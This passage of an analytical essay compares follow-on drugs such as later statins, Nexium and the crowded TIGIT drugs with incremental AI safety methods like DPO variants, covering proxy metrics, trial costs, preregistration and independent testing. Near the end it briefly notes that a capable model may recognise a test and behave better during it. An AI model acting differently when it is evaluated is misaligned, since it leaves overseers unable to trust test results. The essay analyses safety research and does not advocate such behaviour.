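Patients wanted to avoid heart attacks and live longer, and lower cholesterol was only a proxy for that. Researchers could check the proxy against these outcomes because heart patients have heart attacks often enough to count. In 2004, the PROVE IT trial compared a high dose of atorvastatin with a standard dose of pravastatin in about 4,000 patients, and found fewer deaths and major cardiovascular events in the atorvastatin group. The trial tested the higher dose as much as the newer drug.

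Cerivastatin, another late statin, shows why cholesterol reduction wasn't enough as a proxy. It lowered cholesterol so well that a ranking of statins by that measure alone could have placed it near the top, but its maker withdrew it after some patients suffered fatal muscle damage.

Nexium is a better example of a follow-on drug that added little. Like its predecessor Prilosec, it treats acid reflux. Prilosec is a mixture of two mirror-image forms of one molecule, and Nexium contains only one of them. The Tanimoto score doesn't distinguish between mirror-image forms, so it gives the pair a perfect 1. Some of the trials that favoured Nexium compared 40 milligrams of it with 20 of Prilosec, which made it hard to tell whether the drug itself was better or the larger dose explained the result. Papers on DPO variants have a similar problem if researchers tune the new method more carefully than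 the old one.

Atorvastatin and Nexium were both follow-on drugs from large companies, and both sold extremely well, so neither the label "follow-on" nor sales could show which one added a lot and which added little. Researchers had to compare new drugs with old ones in trials to find out.

### Crowding around a few targets

Drug development is concentrated on a small share of targets. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) counted about 13,600 pairings of a drug in development with a known target at the end of 2024. A quarter of the pairings involved just 37 targets, about 2% of all the targets. In Arb Research's catalogue of AI safety work, the five largest of 74 agendas, or 7%, made up a quarter of the items. But a drug target is a much narrower category than a research agenda, so this doesn't show that drug development is more concentrated than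 safety research.

L.E.K. also found that the number of targets entering development for the first time fell from about 100 a year before the pandemic to about 30 in 2024, even though the number of drugs in development nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024. Some of the fall may be an artefact of the data, because L.E.K. had to leave out about 11,000 drugs with no specified target, and companies may keep their newest targets secret. The firm sells advice on choosing what to develop, so it has some interest in finding a problem.

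The history of TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells, shows how badly crowding can go. In 2020 Roche presented a trial of 135 lung cancer patients, all of whom received standard treatment. According to *The ballad of TIGIT*, tumours responded in 31% of the patients who were also given Roche's TIGIT drug, compared with 16% of those also given a placebo. *The Right Key, the Wrong Lock*, a 2026 review, points out that most of the large trials of TIGIT drugs began shortly after this one small success.

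Roche's large trial in lung cancer then failed. Patients who received the drug lived a median of 23.1 months, compared with 16.9 for the others, but *TIGIT in cancer* reports that chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.22). Other companies abandoned their versions. In *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman (2026) counted 30 TIGIT drugs from 21 companies. Nearly 49,000 patients had enrolled in 220 trials, at a cost of $3.1–3.6 billion, and no regulator had approved any of the drugs by November 2025.

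Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023) found in *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition* that 16 cancer drugs targeting the growth-factor receptor IGF-1R had gone through 183 trials with over 12,000 patients, and none was approved for cancer. There had been some warning in the published animal data they analysed, half of which showed the drugs slowing tumour growth by less than 50%.

Later statins and TIGIT drugs were both developed for crowded targets, but there was much better evidence that the statin target was sound. If the biology is wrong, all 30 drugs for an unproven target fail together, much like safeguards that share a weakness. Preference training is known to make current chatbots follow instructions, so its variants resemble later statins when used for that purpose. They are closer to the TIGIT drugs when used to control a system much more capable than people, because nobody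 has shown that preference training works for that.

Work on crowded targets can also produce breakthroughs. Scientists identified RAS genes as a cause of human cancer in the early 1980s, then failed for decades to make useful drugs against the proteins these genes produce. One of these proteins, KRAS, is among L.E.K.'s 37 crowded targets, with 156 drugs. In 2026 daraxonrasib, which blocks several RAS proteins, raised median survival from 6.7 to 13.2 months in patients with previously treated metastatic pancreatic cancer. The drug would not add to a count of new targets, because its novelty was in its chemistry.

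*The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, which describes this trial, argues that AI could make crowding worse. AI makes it cheaper to design a drug for a known target, but it can't supply the years of human data that a new target requires. A company that already relies on an unproven technology also has good reason to avoid an unproven target. The essay gives examples but doesn't test this prediction, though Anthropic's automated safety researchers behaved similarly, mostly refining already popular methods.

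### Point-by-point comparison with AI safety

| | Follow-on drugs | Variants of AI safety methods |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Drug sales and investors | AI companies, a few large donors and some governments |
| Cost of a variant | Millions of dollars per trial | Often under $100 for a test on a small model, far more on a large one |
| Who tests it | The company, with outside hospitals and a regulator | Mostly the inventors, sometimes other researchers |
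| Outcome measured | Survival, symptoms or a surrogate such as cholesterol | Mostly benchmark scores and other proxy metrics |
| Cost of a failure | Harm to patients and a large financial loss | Little in the laboratory, possibly a great deal after release |

Drug companies earn money from patients and insurers, who have some reason to care whether a drug works. German insurers pay more for drugs with proven added benefit. An AI company that adopts a better safety method may gain a more useful product, but it gets no comparable payment for reducing a danger that falls mostly on other people. Donors care about that danger, but they can't tell how much a given method reduces it.

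The TIGIT trials cost about $15 million each on average, while the training runs in the comparison of 20 preference-training methods described earlier cost about $90 in total. Drug companies prefer known targets largely because failures are expensive. Failures cost much less for safety researchers who work on small models, so the case for trying unfamiliar methods should be stronger in AI safety than in medicine, at least for ideas that a small model can test. Cheap experiments also make variants less wasteful. Testing 20 versions of a loss function costs far less than testing 20 versions of a cancer drug, although the researchers' time is still expensive.

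A drawback of low-cost experiments is that anyone can run one several ways and publish the best result. Drug companies normally have to say in advance what they will measure and what will count as success. In Roche's lung cancer trial, the TIGIT drug delayed tumour growth by a median of 1.4 months, with a p-value of 0.02. The trial failed on this measure because its designers had set a threshold of 0.01. Many machine learning papers would have reported the same result as an improvement.

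Drug companies pay for most of their own trials, so the testing isn't fully independent. But outside doctors treat the patients, separate boards monitor safety, and a regulator examines the results. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, finds few equivalents in AI. It estimates that safety and quality measures account for 50–90% of drug development costs, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage on them. The gap is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest, since the drug figure includes trials that also test whether a drug works.

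The same essay proposes borrowing the statistics of drug trials. If a fault occurs in one test in 1,000, the chance of missing it in 3,000 independent tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company that saw no faults in 3,000 tests could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. This works only if the tests resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when users are inventive and some are malicious.

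Drugs and AI safety methods differ mainly in what their tests measure. Developers eventually have to test a drug in patients, whereas researchers judge most safety methods by proxy metrics, some of them so noisy that an audit found they couldn't reliably distinguish similar SAE designs. Medicine uses proxies too. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* found that nearly half of the main trials behind the novel drugs approved in 2020 used a surrogate measure. But doctors can later find out whether a surrogate was misleading, as they did with cerivastatin. Safety researchers can do the same for today's models by studying how they behave after release, but they can't yet do it for systems far more capable than any that exist.

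A failed drug can harm the people who take it, and trials of the TIGIT drugs that companies had abandoned by November 2025 had enrolled nearly 15,000 patients. A failed AI safety method usually harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory, but it becomes dangerous if it seems to work and a company relies on it. A regulator can withdraw a drug after the first deaths, but an AI system that caused an irreversible disaster would leave no chance to correct the method.

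### Where the comparison fails

Drug trials often don't show whether a new drug is better than existing ones, which is what critics of incremental work want to know. Suppose that over five years 10 in 100 patients on a placebo have a heart attack, compared with seven on an existing drug and eight on a new one. A large enough trial against placebo would show that the new drug works, and the drug could be approved despite being worse than the old one. Of the main trials behind the 2020 approvals, 28% didn't even have a control group running at the same time and instead used historical records or some other comparison.

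AI safety does better at direct comparisons. Drug companies can often avoid testing a new drug against an existing one, but researchers who propose a variant of DPO normally compare it with DPO. Their results are still often unreliable for other reasons, as the controlled tests showed.

Some follow-on drugs are also valuable even if their average effect is no better, because patients respond differently. Someone who gets muscle pain from one statin may tolerate another. AI developers can benefit from variety too, since the best preference-training method seems to depend on the model and the task. But they can usually try several methods and keep the best, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to their starting condition to test each of six drugs.

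Human biology changes little over decades, so a statin that prevented heart attacks in the 1990s still prevents them. AI companies replace their models every few months, so evidence about a safety method from one model may not apply to the next. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas a patient's body can't detect a drug trial and change its cholesterol levels in response.

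Drug testing is also designed mainly to protect the people who take the drug. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that testers do not look for ways someone could use the drug against others. Many AI safety methods have to withstand that kind of deliberate misuse, so a variant that scores no better on average could still be useful if it stops attackers who have learned to defeat the original.
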